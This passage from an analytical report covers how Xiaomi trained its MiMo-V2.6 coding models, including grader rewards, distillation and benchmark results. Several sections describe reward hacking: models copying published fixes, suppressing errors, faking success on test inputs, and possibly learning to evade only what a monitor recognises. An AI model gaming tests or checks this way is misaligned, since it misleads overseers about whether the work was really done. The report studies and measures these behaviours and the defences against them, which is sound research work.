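A careful programmer could fix the calendar program's crash on entries without a date by adding a check for an empty date, while a careless one could make the program ignore every error in that part of the code, including errors unrelated to dates. Both patches stop the crash and pass the tests, so GRPO gives them the same advantage.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes audits of models that Xiaomi trained with and without a quality grader. Those trained without one increasingly suppressed errors, loosened input checks and added code for situations that might never come up. These habits make a patch slightly more likely to pass hidden tests, but they also make the program harder to maintain.

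Xiaomi therefore had agents grade the quality of the coding attempts. It used one method for some of the tasks the model usually solves, and another for the rest.

### Groupwise Reward Synthesis

When a model usually solves a task, all 16 attempts often pass, and the model then can't learn anything from the test results alone. For some of these tasks, Xiaomi collected several attempts in advance and had an agent study them together with the task and the code. The agent then wrote one list of criteria for the solution, such as whether it handles unusual cases and fits the surrounding code, and another for the model's behavior, such as whether it gathered evidence before editing and checked the effects of its changes.

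The agent uses the attempts only to help it find good criteria. It does not turn a choice from one successful attempt into a requirement for all, and it can add a requirement that no attempt met.

During training, a grader agent enters the environment of each new attempt, inspects the result and gives it a score for each list. The reward is the product of three numbers:

*R* = test result × solution score × behavior score

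The test result is 1 or 0, so a failed attempt gets a reward of 0 however tidy it is. Suppose all 16 attempts pass, and the other scores run from 0 to 1. Eight careful attempts score 0.9 for the solution and 1.0 for behavior, which multiply to a reward of 0.90. The other eight score 0.7 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.56. The group's average is 0.73, so the careful attempts have an advantage of +0.17 and the others −0.17. Training then makes the careless solutions less likely, even though they passed.

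Xiaomi reports no comparison of runs with and without this method, so its effect is unknown. The model could also learn to exploit the fixed criteria, although it benefits from meeting them only if it also passes the tests.

### Groupwise Advantage Redistribution

For the remaining coding tasks, Xiaomi relied mainly on a method that compares the attempts at each task during training. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. A grader agent receives all the attempts in one workspace, along with the code and the test results. It reads a summary of each attempt, examines the important parts more closely and can run its own checks. It must support any criticism with evidence, such as a line in the patch.

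The grader gives each passing solution 1 to 5 points on five criteria. The choice of approach counts for 30% of the total, precision for 25%, and keeping changes to a minimum for 20%. Avoiding side effects counts for 15% and consistency with the existing code for 10%. The solutions then fall into three tiers, which determine a quality factor *f*. These are the factors for Flash:

| Tier | Solutions in it | Quality factor |
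|---|---|---|
| Top | At least 4 points on every criterion and no serious problems | 1 for the best, 0.9 for the others |
| Middle | All solutions that fit neither of the other tiers | From 0.85 down to 0.4, by rank |
| Bottom | Major defects, such as an unrequested rewrite or a workaround that only suits the tests | 0.2 |

Multiplying each passing attempt's advantage by its factor would favor the better solutions, but it would also reduce the total reinforcement for success. Xiaomi therefore scales all the passing attempts back up by a common number λ:

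*A*′ᵢ = λ *f*ᵢ *A*ᵢ, where λ = Σ *A*ⱼ / Σ *f*ⱼ *A*ⱼ

Both sums cover only the passing attempts. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass starts with an advantage of 0.75. With factors of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, λ is 3 / 2.25, or about 1.33:

| Passing attempt | Original advantage | Quality factor | After the discount | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
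| C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | – | 2.25 | 3 |

The twelve failures each keep their −0.25, so the group still adds up to zero. Attempts C and D remain positive, and the model still learns from them, but only half as much as from A and B.

When only one attempt passes, the scaling cancels the discount completely because there is no better solution to receive the credit. Xiaomi therefore caps λ, at 1.5 in the Flash experiments, and then shifts all 16 advantages equally so that they add up to zero again. A single passing attempt in the bottom tier then has an advantage of about 0.32 instead of 0.94.

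Dong and colleagues first used Claude Opus 5 as the grader, which took about 2,000 seconds per group. They then switched to a version of V2.6-Pro from before reinforcement learning, which cut the time to about 600 seconds. They describe the new grader's accuracy as good but give no figure.

Xiaomi also compares attempts with each other on open-ended visual tasks, such as designing a website. A grader first checks fixed criteria, such as whether the page runs and follows the instructions, then picks out the clearly stronger and weaker designs. When the task is to copy a given design, the reward comes mostly from a program that measures how similar the two images are.

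Models can also exploit visual graders. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found that models wrote longer and longer page code when the grader saw only the code and screenshots. A grader that operated the page in a browser avoided the problem. Xiaomi doesn't say whether its grader clicks through the pages.

### The comparison on Flash

Dong and colleagues trained Flash on coding tasks alone, once with redistribution and once with test results only. Each step covered 128 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They stopped the run that used only test results at step 28 because its results were getting worse. SWE-bench Pro, in the table below, is a set of difficult problems from real software projects.

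| Measure at step 28 | Without grading | With grading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, pass rate | 50.2% | 62.2% |
| DeepSWE, turns per attempt | 132.3 | 111.6 |
| DeepSWE, tokens per attempt | 191,900 | 172,900 |
| SWE-bench Pro, turns per attempt | 58.4 | 54.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, tokens per attempt | 79,900 | 68,600 |
| Quality of DeepSWE solutions (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.03 |

The 12-point difference on DeepSWE overstates the gain, because the ungraded run had already passed its peak. It had reached 58.5% at step 20, and the graded run peaked about 5 points higher, at 63.4%, at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, the ungraded run leveled off at about 59%, and the graded one reached 62.5% at step 52. Much of the benefit therefore came from being able to train for longer.

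Claude Opus 5 scored the quality of solutions to 30 DeepSWE tasks without knowing which run each came from. The share of solutions in the top tier rose from 25.4% to 34.3%. Opus used the same five criteria as the grader in training, so the result mainly confirms that the trained model learned what Xiaomi rewarded. It is weaker evidence that human developers would prefer the code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the benchmark of acceptable code changes in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, is a better test of that. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that open models in general still had significant room for improvement.

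In another run, which used the discounts without the scaling, the penalties for failure outweighed the rewards for success. The model's entropy rose from 0.36 to 0.91 in 30 steps, and the average training attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens. With scaling, entropy rose only to 0.51 and length to 69,900 tokens. At step 28, the unscaled run scored 56.2% on DeepSWE, six percentage points below the run with scaling.

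Xiaomi used redistribution in the main run of both models but did not repeat that run without it. Redistribution may have had a smaller effect there than in the Flash experiment, which averaged the loss over all tokens, because the main run's equal weighting of tasks already limited length.

### Penalties for length and faulty tool calls

Xiaomi also deducts some reward from successful attempts that are much longer than others at the same task. The software takes a chosen percentile of the successful attempts' lengths as the reference length ℓ*. For an attempt in which the model wrote ℓ tokens, the deduction is

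*X* × [(ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (*s* − δ)]^γ

Here δ is the excess length that Xiaomi tolerates, *s* is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum *X*, and γ controls how quickly the deduction grows. The software limits the part in brackets to between 0 and 1. Xiaomi hasn't published its settings, but suppose that δ is 0.2, *s* is 1, *X* is 0.2 and γ is 1. If the reference length is 50,000 tokens, a successful attempt of 80,000 is 60% longer than the reference. The part in brackets is then 0.5, so the deduction is 0.1 and the attempt earns 0.9.

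Failed attempts are exempt, as are tasks on which too few attempts succeed. This lets a model that has barely learned to solve a problem keep exploring at length.

Other rules apply to individual turns. A successful attempt may include a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or one with badly formed arguments. With a single advantage for the whole attempt, training would reinforce the mistake along with the good work. Xiaomi's software therefore treats the tokens of a faulty call differently:

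| Tokens | In a successful attempt | In a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool call | No reinforcement | A larger penalty than usual |
| Everything else | Slightly more reinforcement | A slightly smaller penalty |

The changes in the bottom row keep the batch totals the same, within limits. Suppose the failed attempts contain 1 million ordinary tokens and 10,000 tokens in faulty calls, all with the same advantage. If Xiaomi doubles the penalty on the faulty tokens, the penalty on the ordinary ones falls by 1%.

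### Why attempts still grew longer

The technical report's abstract describes the grading as a way to steer the model toward shorter solutions, but token use generally rose with the scores during the main run. The Flash experiment explains most of this discrepancy. Grading kept attempts shorter than they would have been without it, but even with the full method, the average training attempt grew by about half in 30 steps.

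The length penalty can't prevent such growth, because it compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. If every attempt becomes 20% longer, the reference length also rises by 20% and the deductions stay the same. Some of the extra length is probably useful, since a model that reads more code and tests its changes needs more tokens. "More token-efficient" is therefore accurate only compared with training without these measures.

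### Copying a published fix

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the task or its checker instead of doing the task as intended. In Xiaomi's coding tasks, the most common form was looking up the answer. Many tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed, and the repaired code is public. The agent would find a newer version of the software, or the discussion where developers had solved the problem, and copy the fix. In one case, the task was to correct a misleading error message in the astronomy software Astropy, and the model decided to look at the project's current code online.

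A human programmer might do the same, and an employer would often be glad. But in training, copying earns the model the full reward without giving it any practice in finding bugs, and copying doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

The problem also affects other companies' models. Jain, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, examined how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved problems from SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the existing fix. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access.

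### Xiaomi's defenses

Xiaomi's defenses against reward hacking begin in mid-training. Xiaomi collected cases of cheating from early experiments and had MiMo reflect on its faulty reasoning, rewrite the faulty turn and continue with the actual task. It then used the corrected examples as training data. Xiaomi says they improved the model's behavior but gives no measurements.

Xiaomi then cleaned the environments by removing later versions of each project from the stored history, deleting leftover files that could reveal the solution, and blocking access to outside sources of the fix. It also instructed the model not to look for existing solutions. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar cleanup of another team's training environments, which had the same kinds of leaks, including forgotten copies of the finished code.

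Next, a "hack agent" searched the cleaned environments for remaining leaks. Xiaomi gave it examples of known tricks, and it found many new ones. After each round, Xiaomi repaired the environments and ran the agent again, until the agent found no successful exploits in any of them.

That standard is demanding, but it depends on how good the hack agent is. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites an audit by the testing firm Vals AI titled *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. The audit presumably covers the roughly 3,000 coding tasks that Xiaomi released, since outsiders can't inspect the others. If those tasks went through the full cleanup, the hack agent missed many leaks.

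During training, Xiaomi regularly audited the trajectories for tricks that earlier checks had missed. The same grader that compares passing solutions also checked for signs that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer. When it confirmed a case, the software set that attempt's reward to zero and recalculated the advantages for the whole group. For example, if one of four passing attempts in a group of 16 is found to be copied, the average reward falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The copied attempt's advantage changes from +0.75 to −0.19, so training now discourages it, while the advantage of the other three passing attempts rises to +0.81.

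### What the 2% figure leaves out

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories (about 500 of the 25,088 in each step) throughout both runs. They did little harm because the software had already removed their reward.

Undetected hacks are a greater danger than detected ones because they earn undeserved rewards. If 2% of trajectories are confirmed hacks, another 2% went undetected if the grader catches half of all hacks, or another 18% if it catches only one in ten. Xiaomi could estimate the detection rate by planting known hacks among normal attempts and counting how many the grader catches, but it reports no such test. As with the office tasks, the grader may also miss the same problems that the model misses.

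The count probably also omits a second kind of cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the reasoning of OpenAI models during training, one of which planned to recognize a test by its empty input and report success without doing the work. In the system that Dong and colleagues describe, a workaround made only for the tests puts a solution in the bottom tier, so the model earns less reward for it, but usually still more than for an honest failure.

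Even so, hacking is unlikely to explain the higher DeepSWE scores. That benchmark uses original tasks, so there should be no published fix to copy.

### Hacking in other models

Xiaomi doesn't report how often the model would have cheated without the defenses, but an experiment by the Qwen Team suggests that the share could have been large. The team trained one of its models with and without a monitor that penalized suspicious behavior. On three versions of SWE-bench, the monitor cut the share of attempts in which the model tried to cheat from 37.8% to 1.3%, and the share of problems solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, the team used the same monitor to count the cheating, so the model may partly have learned to avoid only what the monitor recognized.

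After the Qwen Team cleaned the environments, its model still retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of training attempts. Of those attempts, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Reinforcement learning will strengthen copying as long as copying is rewarded.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) supports fixing the environment rather than only penalizing the model. When a success looked suspicious, a second model tried to repair the task while training continued. The system accepted a repair only if the trick stopped working and a legitimate solution still passed. Over 20 controlled runs, reward hacking fell from 36.9% to 0.06%, a better result than penalties based on the same detector achieved. Xiaomi both fixed environments and penalized the model, but its report describes no such automatic repair during training.

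Gui tested whether finished models still have the habit, using difficult tasks from large open-source projects in a sealed environment that contained no answers. MiMo-V2.6-Flash searched for answers on four of the ten tasks from the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also did so on four, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on six. One of the four was a build failure, where some of the searching was ordinary work.

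These results don't contradict Xiaomi's figure. Gui counted attempts to cheat in any of three runs on unusually hard tasks, while Xiaomi counted confirmed cases across all its training. The instructions may also matter, since Xiaomi's training tasks explicitly prohibited looking for existing solutions and Gui describes no such rule. The model may have learned to follow that rule when it is given but still look for solutions when it isn't.

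Gui believes that models pick up the habit from training environments that leak answers. That is plausible, but Gui trained no models to test it. Behavior also varies with the setup. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear sign of cheating in Gui's sealed environment, although Jain had caught the same model retrieving most of its successful fixes when it could.

Some researchers worry that a model rewarded for cheating at code will become dishonest in other ways. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models trained on exploitable tasks seemed to seek the appearance of success, but mostly on tasks similar to those in training. The more immediate risk for V2.6's users is that the searches Gui observed could reach other projects and stored passwords on a programmer's own computer, so it is safer to run the model in an isolated environment.

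## Distillation after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a dependable way to score each attempt. Xiaomi considers this hard for long game-development projects, scientific research and embodied intelligence (AI for robots and other physical machines). A program can check that a game starts and that the jump key works, but it can't easily measure whether the tenth level is worth playing. Testing a new idea for a battery might take months of laboratory work.

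To cover such work, Xiaomi added another stage after the main run. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how this stage distills the skills of several specialist models into the model the run produced. Xiaomi calls the method Multi-Prefix Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD2).

### The earlier method, MOPD

Xiaomi first described MOPD in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. The method starts with a model trained on example solutions. Xiaomi makes several copies of it and trains each by reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software. These copies are the teachers, and the original model is the student. The student attempts tasks from all the fields. For each attempt, the teacher for that field calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, given the tokens before it.

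The advantage of token *t* compares the teacher's probability τₜ with the student's probability πₜ:

*A*ₜ = log τₜ − log πₜ

Suppose the student is repairing a game in which the player falls through the floor:

| What the student's token begins | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check for contact with the floor | 20% | 60% | +1.10 |
| A comment on the change | 50% | 50% | 0 |
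| A command to delete the level | 30% | 3% | −2.30 |

Training makes the floor check more likely and the deletion less likely, and leaves the likelihood of the comment unchanged. In the main run, by contrast, every token of an attempt started with the same advantage. The teacher also removes the need to compare several attempts at a task, so the student needs to try each task only once. The teachers added almost no time to the training, because reading a finished attempt is much quicker than writing one.

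A simpler kind of distillation has the student copy attempts that the teacher wrote. The student trains only on situations that the teacher reaches, so if it later makes a mistake the teacher would not make, it has not been trained to recover. With MOPD, the student writes the attempts itself and gets feedback on its own mistakes.

### How MOPD compares with the alternatives

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with other ways of combining skills, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in mathematics, instruction following and software. In the table, a score of 0 means no improvement on the starting model, and 1 means the combined model is as good as the specialist in each field.

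| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.94 |
| One mixed reinforcement learning run | 0.88 |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 0.86 |
| Copying the specialists' recorded attempts | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning in one field after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |

MOPD's lead over the mixed run is small. On SWE-bench Verified, MOPD solved 50.4% of the problems and the mixed run 48.8%, a difference of eight problems out of 500 in a single round of testing. The mixed run did better on one of the two mathematics tests. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work on simpler methods, in which training a model to copy recorded attempts matched MOPD when well tuned, and merging the parameters recovered most of the gains.

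Ma and colleagues also found that the student reached its teachers' level in software after about 30,000 attempts, while the mixed run needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each field. But the 30,000 excludes the roughly 150,000 attempts used to train the software teacher, so MOPD saves few attempts if the teachers don't exist yet.

The results are better evidence that MOPD preserves the teachers' abilities. In MiMo-V2-Flash, the student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests. It scored 0.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2 points lower on an instruction-following test.

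Given this study, Xiaomi's decision to begin V2.6 with a mixed run is a little surprising. One possible reason is that V2.6's tasks are more alike. Most involve an agent that reads files, uses tools and checks its work, whereas a mathematics problem and a software repair share few steps.

### Why a stronger teacher can be worse

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the student then scored 51.6%, below both the 65.3% it reached with the original teacher and the 54.5% it scored before any distillation. With another version of the loss, training broke down and the score fell to 0.4%.

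The larger model wrote in a different style. At the start of training, its probabilities differed from the student's nearly five times as much as the original teacher's did. It therefore gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student learned mainly what to avoid. A teacher that started as a copy of the student doesn't have this problem.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant called Δ-MOPD, which is meant to help when the teachers have different origins. Δ-MOPD measures how each teacher's predictions changed during its specialized training and applies only those changes to the student's starting predictions.

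### The teachers in MOPD2

Xiaomi used two kinds of teachers for V2.6. It trained one kind by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks with results it could check. The other kind learned from synthetic demonstrations, which are artificially produced examples of good work, in areas where Xiaomi couldn't check results.

Training a teacher on demonstrations of open-ended work still requires someone to judge which demonstrations are good enough, and the student will pick up whatever faults they contain. Xiaomi calls its demonstrations high-quality but doesn't explain who or what produced them, or how it selected them.

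Xiaomi also doesn't say how many teachers it used. Another developer's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage with twelve teachers, and explains that adding more doesn't increase the computation for scoring, because only one teacher scores each attempt.

It is also unclear whether the teachers trained by reinforcement learning came from the main run or from separate ones. If Xiaomi trained them separately, "You Only RL Once" isn't literally true, and the $2.62 million cost given for Pro excludes some of the reinforcement learning used to produce the final model.

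### Starting from a saved history

Distillation on the student's full attempts works well as long as the teacher's probabilities are still reliable in the situations those attempts lead to. This is less likely on long tasks. If each turn has a 2% chance of taking the project into a situation unlike any in the teacher's training, the chance of this happening at least once in 200 turns is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A teacher trained only on good demonstrations may never have been trained on a half-broken game with two conflicting versions of the same file, so its probabilities there are a poor guide.

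MOPD2 therefore adds exercises that start from a saved partial trajectory, called a prefix. A trajectory with *k* agent turns gives *k* prefixes, each ending just before one of those turns. The student writes only the next turn, and the teacher scores that turn's tokens.

Take a demonstration with *k* = 4, in which an agent builds a small jumping game:

| Exercise | Saved history | What the student writes |
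|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Its own version of turn 1, the first code for the game |
| 2 | The request, the demonstration's code and the result of saving it | Its own version of turn 2, a test of the game |
| 3 | All of the above, plus a test showing that the player falls through the floor | Its own version of turn 3, a repair |
| 4 | All of the above, plus the demonstration's repair and its result | Its own version of turn 4, a final check |

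In exercise 3, the demonstration might make the floor thicker, while the student's repair checks for contact more often. The teacher scores the student's repair, so the student doesn't have to copy the demonstration. But nobody runs the student's repair, and exercise 4 continues from the demonstration's, even if the student's would have crashed the game.

The student can therefore depart from the demonstration for at most one turn. A demonstration with 300 turns would give 300 such exercises. The student could do them in any order or all at once, without waiting for a game to load or a test to finish.

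Prefixes can also come from the teachers' own attempts. Saving these attempts takes little extra work, because a teacher trained by reinforcement learning has already produced thousands of them.

### The evidence for saved histories

Xiaomi took the idea of single-turn exercises from *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a trade-off in which histories written by the student are more relevant to the mistakes it will make in use, but the teacher's feedback is more reliable on histories the teacher could have written. A student trained only on saved histories never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

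Liao and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a Python tool and on questions that required searches. It matched ordinary on-policy distillation when the teacher could judge the student's histories well, and outperformed it on mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the student. Training needed no tool calls, and each attempt took at most a quarter as long.

Those tasks are far shorter than building a game. Liao and colleagues also selected early turns more often than late ones, because the student's and teacher's histories have diverged less at that point. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) reports that this preference doesn't carry over well to tasks of tens or hundreds of turns, which makes sense because the testing and repairs in a long project come late. Xiaomi doesn't mention favoring early turns, so the criticism may not apply to MOPD2.

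The same study suggests a compromise in which the student begins a task and the teacher completes it. The saved histories then include some of the student's mistakes and how the teacher dealt with them. Xiaomi instead kept full student attempts in the fields where it had suitable teachers trained by reinforcement learning. The student could practice recovering from mistakes in those fields, though perhaps not from the kinds that come up in a game or a research project.

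### What MOPD2 changed

Xiaomi's final results are from after MOPD2. On DeepSWE, Pro's score fell from 72.6 at the end of the main run to 71.9 after MOPD2, while Flash's rose from 65.7 to 67.9. These changes are small enough that they could be chance, which suggests that the models kept their coding skills while learning other things, even though training on new material often damages old abilities.

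It is harder to tell whether the stage achieved its main purpose. Xiaomi says MOPD2 extended the models to games, research and embodied intelligence, but publishes no before-and-after scores for any of them. Xiaomi could have asked people to compare games made by the models before and after MOPD2, without telling them which was which. This would have been too slow for training, where every step needs thousands of scores, but a few hundred comparisons would have been enough for a test.

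### Which version did Xiaomi publish?

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face lists the two main models as "MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL" and "MiMo-V2.6-Flash-RL". The names suggest that these are the models after reinforcement learning but before MOPD2. If so, the final results in the technical report are for different versions from those available to download.

The names alone are weak evidence. In 2025 Xiaomi named the finished version of its first model MiMo-7B-RL to distinguish it from versions with less training, so "RL" could again just mean the finished model.

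Around midday on September 17, the two runs were about $2.3 million short of their final combined cost and were costing $30,900 an hour. At that rate, they would have needed another 75 hours, until the afternoon of September 20. If Pro didn't take over Flash's machines when Flash finished, Pro would have finished around midnight. Any pause for repairs that didn't add to the bill would have delayed the end further.

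The release in the early hours of September 22 left Xiaomi roughly a day, or a day and a half at most, to distill Pro, test the result and upload it. That would have been very fast, though possible if Xiaomi had prepared the teachers in advance. The technical report appeared in October, which left several weeks for MOPD2 after the release. The downloadable Pro is therefore more likely to predate MOPD2.

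It is also unclear whether Xiaomi's own service runs the same version as the download, and which version earned the score of 46. Artificial Analysis lists the tested model only as "MiMo-V2.6-Pro" and links it to the weights on Hugging Face. The firm's cost figures use Xiaomi's prices, so it probably tested the model through Xiaomi's service. The score was out on release day, so the tested version, like the download, is unlikely to have had time for MOPD2.

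However, Xiaomi's table of final results gives Pro a rating of 1673 on GDPval-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index. The technical report cites Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of September 21. If Xiaomi copied the rating from that leaderboard, either Artificial Analysis had tested the version that followed MOPD2, or the table mixes results from two versions.

The sources don't show whether the downloadable model, the one on Xiaomi's service and the one Artificial Analysis tested are the same. This matters little for coding, because the DeepSWE scores are so close. It matters more to someone who tries Pro on Xiaomi's service, likes the games it makes and then downloads the weights, because the downloaded model may lack the training meant for that kind of work. It would be sensible to run the same few projects on both before buying hardware.

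## Results of Pro and Flash on coding and office benchmarks

In Xiaomi's final results, MiMo-V2.6-Pro is about as good at coding and office work as the leading closed models of summer 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* reports results on 11 coding and office benchmarks. Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on eight of them and lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on eight, mostly by a few points. Flash was not far behind Pro. Outside tests have since confirmed that both are strong coding agents, but one showed a much wider gap between them when the user's request was incomplete.

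The scores below are percentages, except for GDPval-AA, which is an Elo rating. A dash means that Xiaomi gives no result.

| Test | What the model has to do | V2.6-Pro | V2.6-Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete long programming tasks | 71.9 | 67.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 19.0 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation | 26.5 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 33.0 | 12.5 |
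| MiMo Code Bench | Solve varied coding tasks chosen by Xiaomi | 63.2 | 61.2 | 68.6 | 59.3 | – | 40.4 |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows across simulated business apps | 53.1 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 16.0 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Finish long jobs that involve several apps and many tools | 76.9 | 73.6 | 80.6 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 49.1 |
| GDPval-AA 2.1 | Produce professional documents and other work files | 1673 | – | 1708 | 1588 | 1595 | 1107 |
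| Agents' Last Exam | Do long professional tasks with checkable results | 31.6 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do complex technical jobs by typing commands | 34.9 | 28.8 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 42.4 | 1.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The same kind of work, in an older and easier edition | 89.9 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 65.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate real web and desktop programs | 82.0 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 | – |
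| JobBench | Do the workplace tasks that experts most want to hand over to AI | 62.0 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 45.4 | 57.4 | 25.0 |

### Where Pro leads and where it trails

Pro's clearest win is on AutomationBench, where it scored 53.1%, compared with 50.3% for Opus 5, the best of the three closed models. A task in this benchmark might require an agent to find late payments in an accounting program, update the customer records and message the right salesperson. The agent has to work out which commands each program accepts and follow the company's rules.

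Pro's AutomationBench result may be slightly inflated. Xiaomi tracked the model's scores on the benchmark throughout reinforcement learning, so any decision it based on them would favor this test over others. It also trained the model on office tasks in simulated workplaces, which resemble AutomationBench's simulated apps.

On Agents' Last Exam, Pro and Opus 5 are level at 31.6%, and no model in the table reached a third.

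How the models compare on Terminal-Bench depends heavily on the difficulty of the version. Pro has the highest score on version 2.1, at 89.9%, but Flash and the three closed models all scored between 84% and 90%. On the much harder version 4.0, Opus 5 scored 49.0% and Pro scored 34.9%. The older V2.5-Pro scored 65.2% on version 2.1 and 1.5% on version 4.0.

If Xiaomi made 198 attempts per model at Terminal-Bench 4.0, as Artificial Analysis does, chance could explain a difference of up to about 10 points between two models. That is more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 5-point lead but less than Opus 5's 14-point lead.

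Opus 5 also leads Pro by 10.5 points on ProgramBench, where the model has to write a program that behaves like an existing one without seeing its source code. Pro therefore trails Opus 5 most on hard command-line work and on building whole programs.

Computer use is new to Xiaomi's flagship, since V2.5-Pro could not process images of a screen. On OSWorld-Verified, Pro scored 82.0%, one point below GPT-5.6 Sol and four below Fable 5, the leader.

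When Pro was released, 新智元 wrote that it could match Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most agent benchmarks. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair, but the one with Opus 5 somewhat overstates Pro's performance.

Pro looks stronger in Xiaomi's table than on the Intelligence Index. It beat Fable 5 on six of the ten tests where both have scores, but Fable 5 led it by four points on the index in September. The table covers only agent work and coding, while half of the index measures other abilities, such as factual knowledge and physics.

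Three of the 11 tests (GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench) also count toward the index and make up 25% of its weight. The index uses Artificial Analysis' own version of one of them. If Artificial Analysis' results are close to those in Xiaomi's table, the three tests account for about 8 of the 20 points that Pro gained over V2.5-Pro.

### Who measured the scores

GDPval-AA is the only test in the table that an outside firm runs, and Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists it among the firm's independent measurements. Pro's rating of 1673 is 35 points below Opus 5's, which on the usual Elo scale means that Opus 5's work would win about 55% of direct comparisons. Pro's work would win about 96% of comparisons with that of its predecessor, V2.5-Pro, so the evidence for improvement doesn't come only from Xiaomi's own testing.

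Xiaomi appears to have tested the MiMo models itself on the other ten benchmarks, but the closed models' scores may come from several sources. All six of the closed models' scores on DeepSWE and ProgramBench are whole numbers, while most of the MiMo scores on those tests are not, so Xiaomi probably took the six from public leaderboards that round their results. If so, the closed models may have been tested with a different harness, and a gap of one or two points on DeepSWE is very weak evidence that one model is better.

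Xiaomi says it ran every rival that offers a choice of reasoning settings at the highest one, so lower settings did not hold down their scores. On the tests where Opus 5 beats Pro, a customer who runs Opus 5 at a cheaper setting would probably see a smaller gap, or none.

MiMo Code Bench is one of three internal benchmarks in the technical report, along with one for cybersecurity and one for visual coding. Outsiders can't check whether its tasks resemble the ones Xiaomi used in training. Pro did not come first on it, which is mildly reassuring, but the score adds little to the evidence from public tests.

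Xiaomi's table includes no Google model and no open-weight model from another company, so it doesn't help a reader choose between Pro and Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. It also compares Pro with closed models that already had successors. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by September 7, and the reference list of *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on collaborative software projects, dates Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to September as well. Xiaomi's statement in its October report that Pro performs comparably to "frontier models" was therefore true of the previous round of releases.

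### Flash compared with Pro

Flash has 30% of Pro's parameters but scored within 2.3 points of Pro on six of the ten tests run on both models. The difference was less than one point on ProgramBench, AutomationBench and JobBench. Flash also outscored V2.5-Pro, a model more than three times its size, on all nine tests for which both have scores.

The gap between Flash and Pro was wider on four tests:

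| Test | Pro | Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 34.9 | 28.8 | 6.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.9 | 67.9 | 4.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 31.6 | 27.6 | 4.0 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 76.9 | 73.6 | 3.3 |

Pro scored higher than Flash on all ten tests. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but if the two models were equally good, Pro would score higher on all ten only about once in a thousand times. Pro is almost certainly the better agent, though usually by a small margin.

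One possible reason for the wider gaps is that small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model with a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would finish 82% of 100-step jobs, and one with a 0.3% chance would finish 74%. This can't be the whole explanation, because rebuilding a program for ProgramBench is also a long task, and the models were almost level there.

The difference is much larger in cybersecurity, where Pro scored nearly twice as high as Flash on one test of writing working attacks.

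### When the instructions are incomplete

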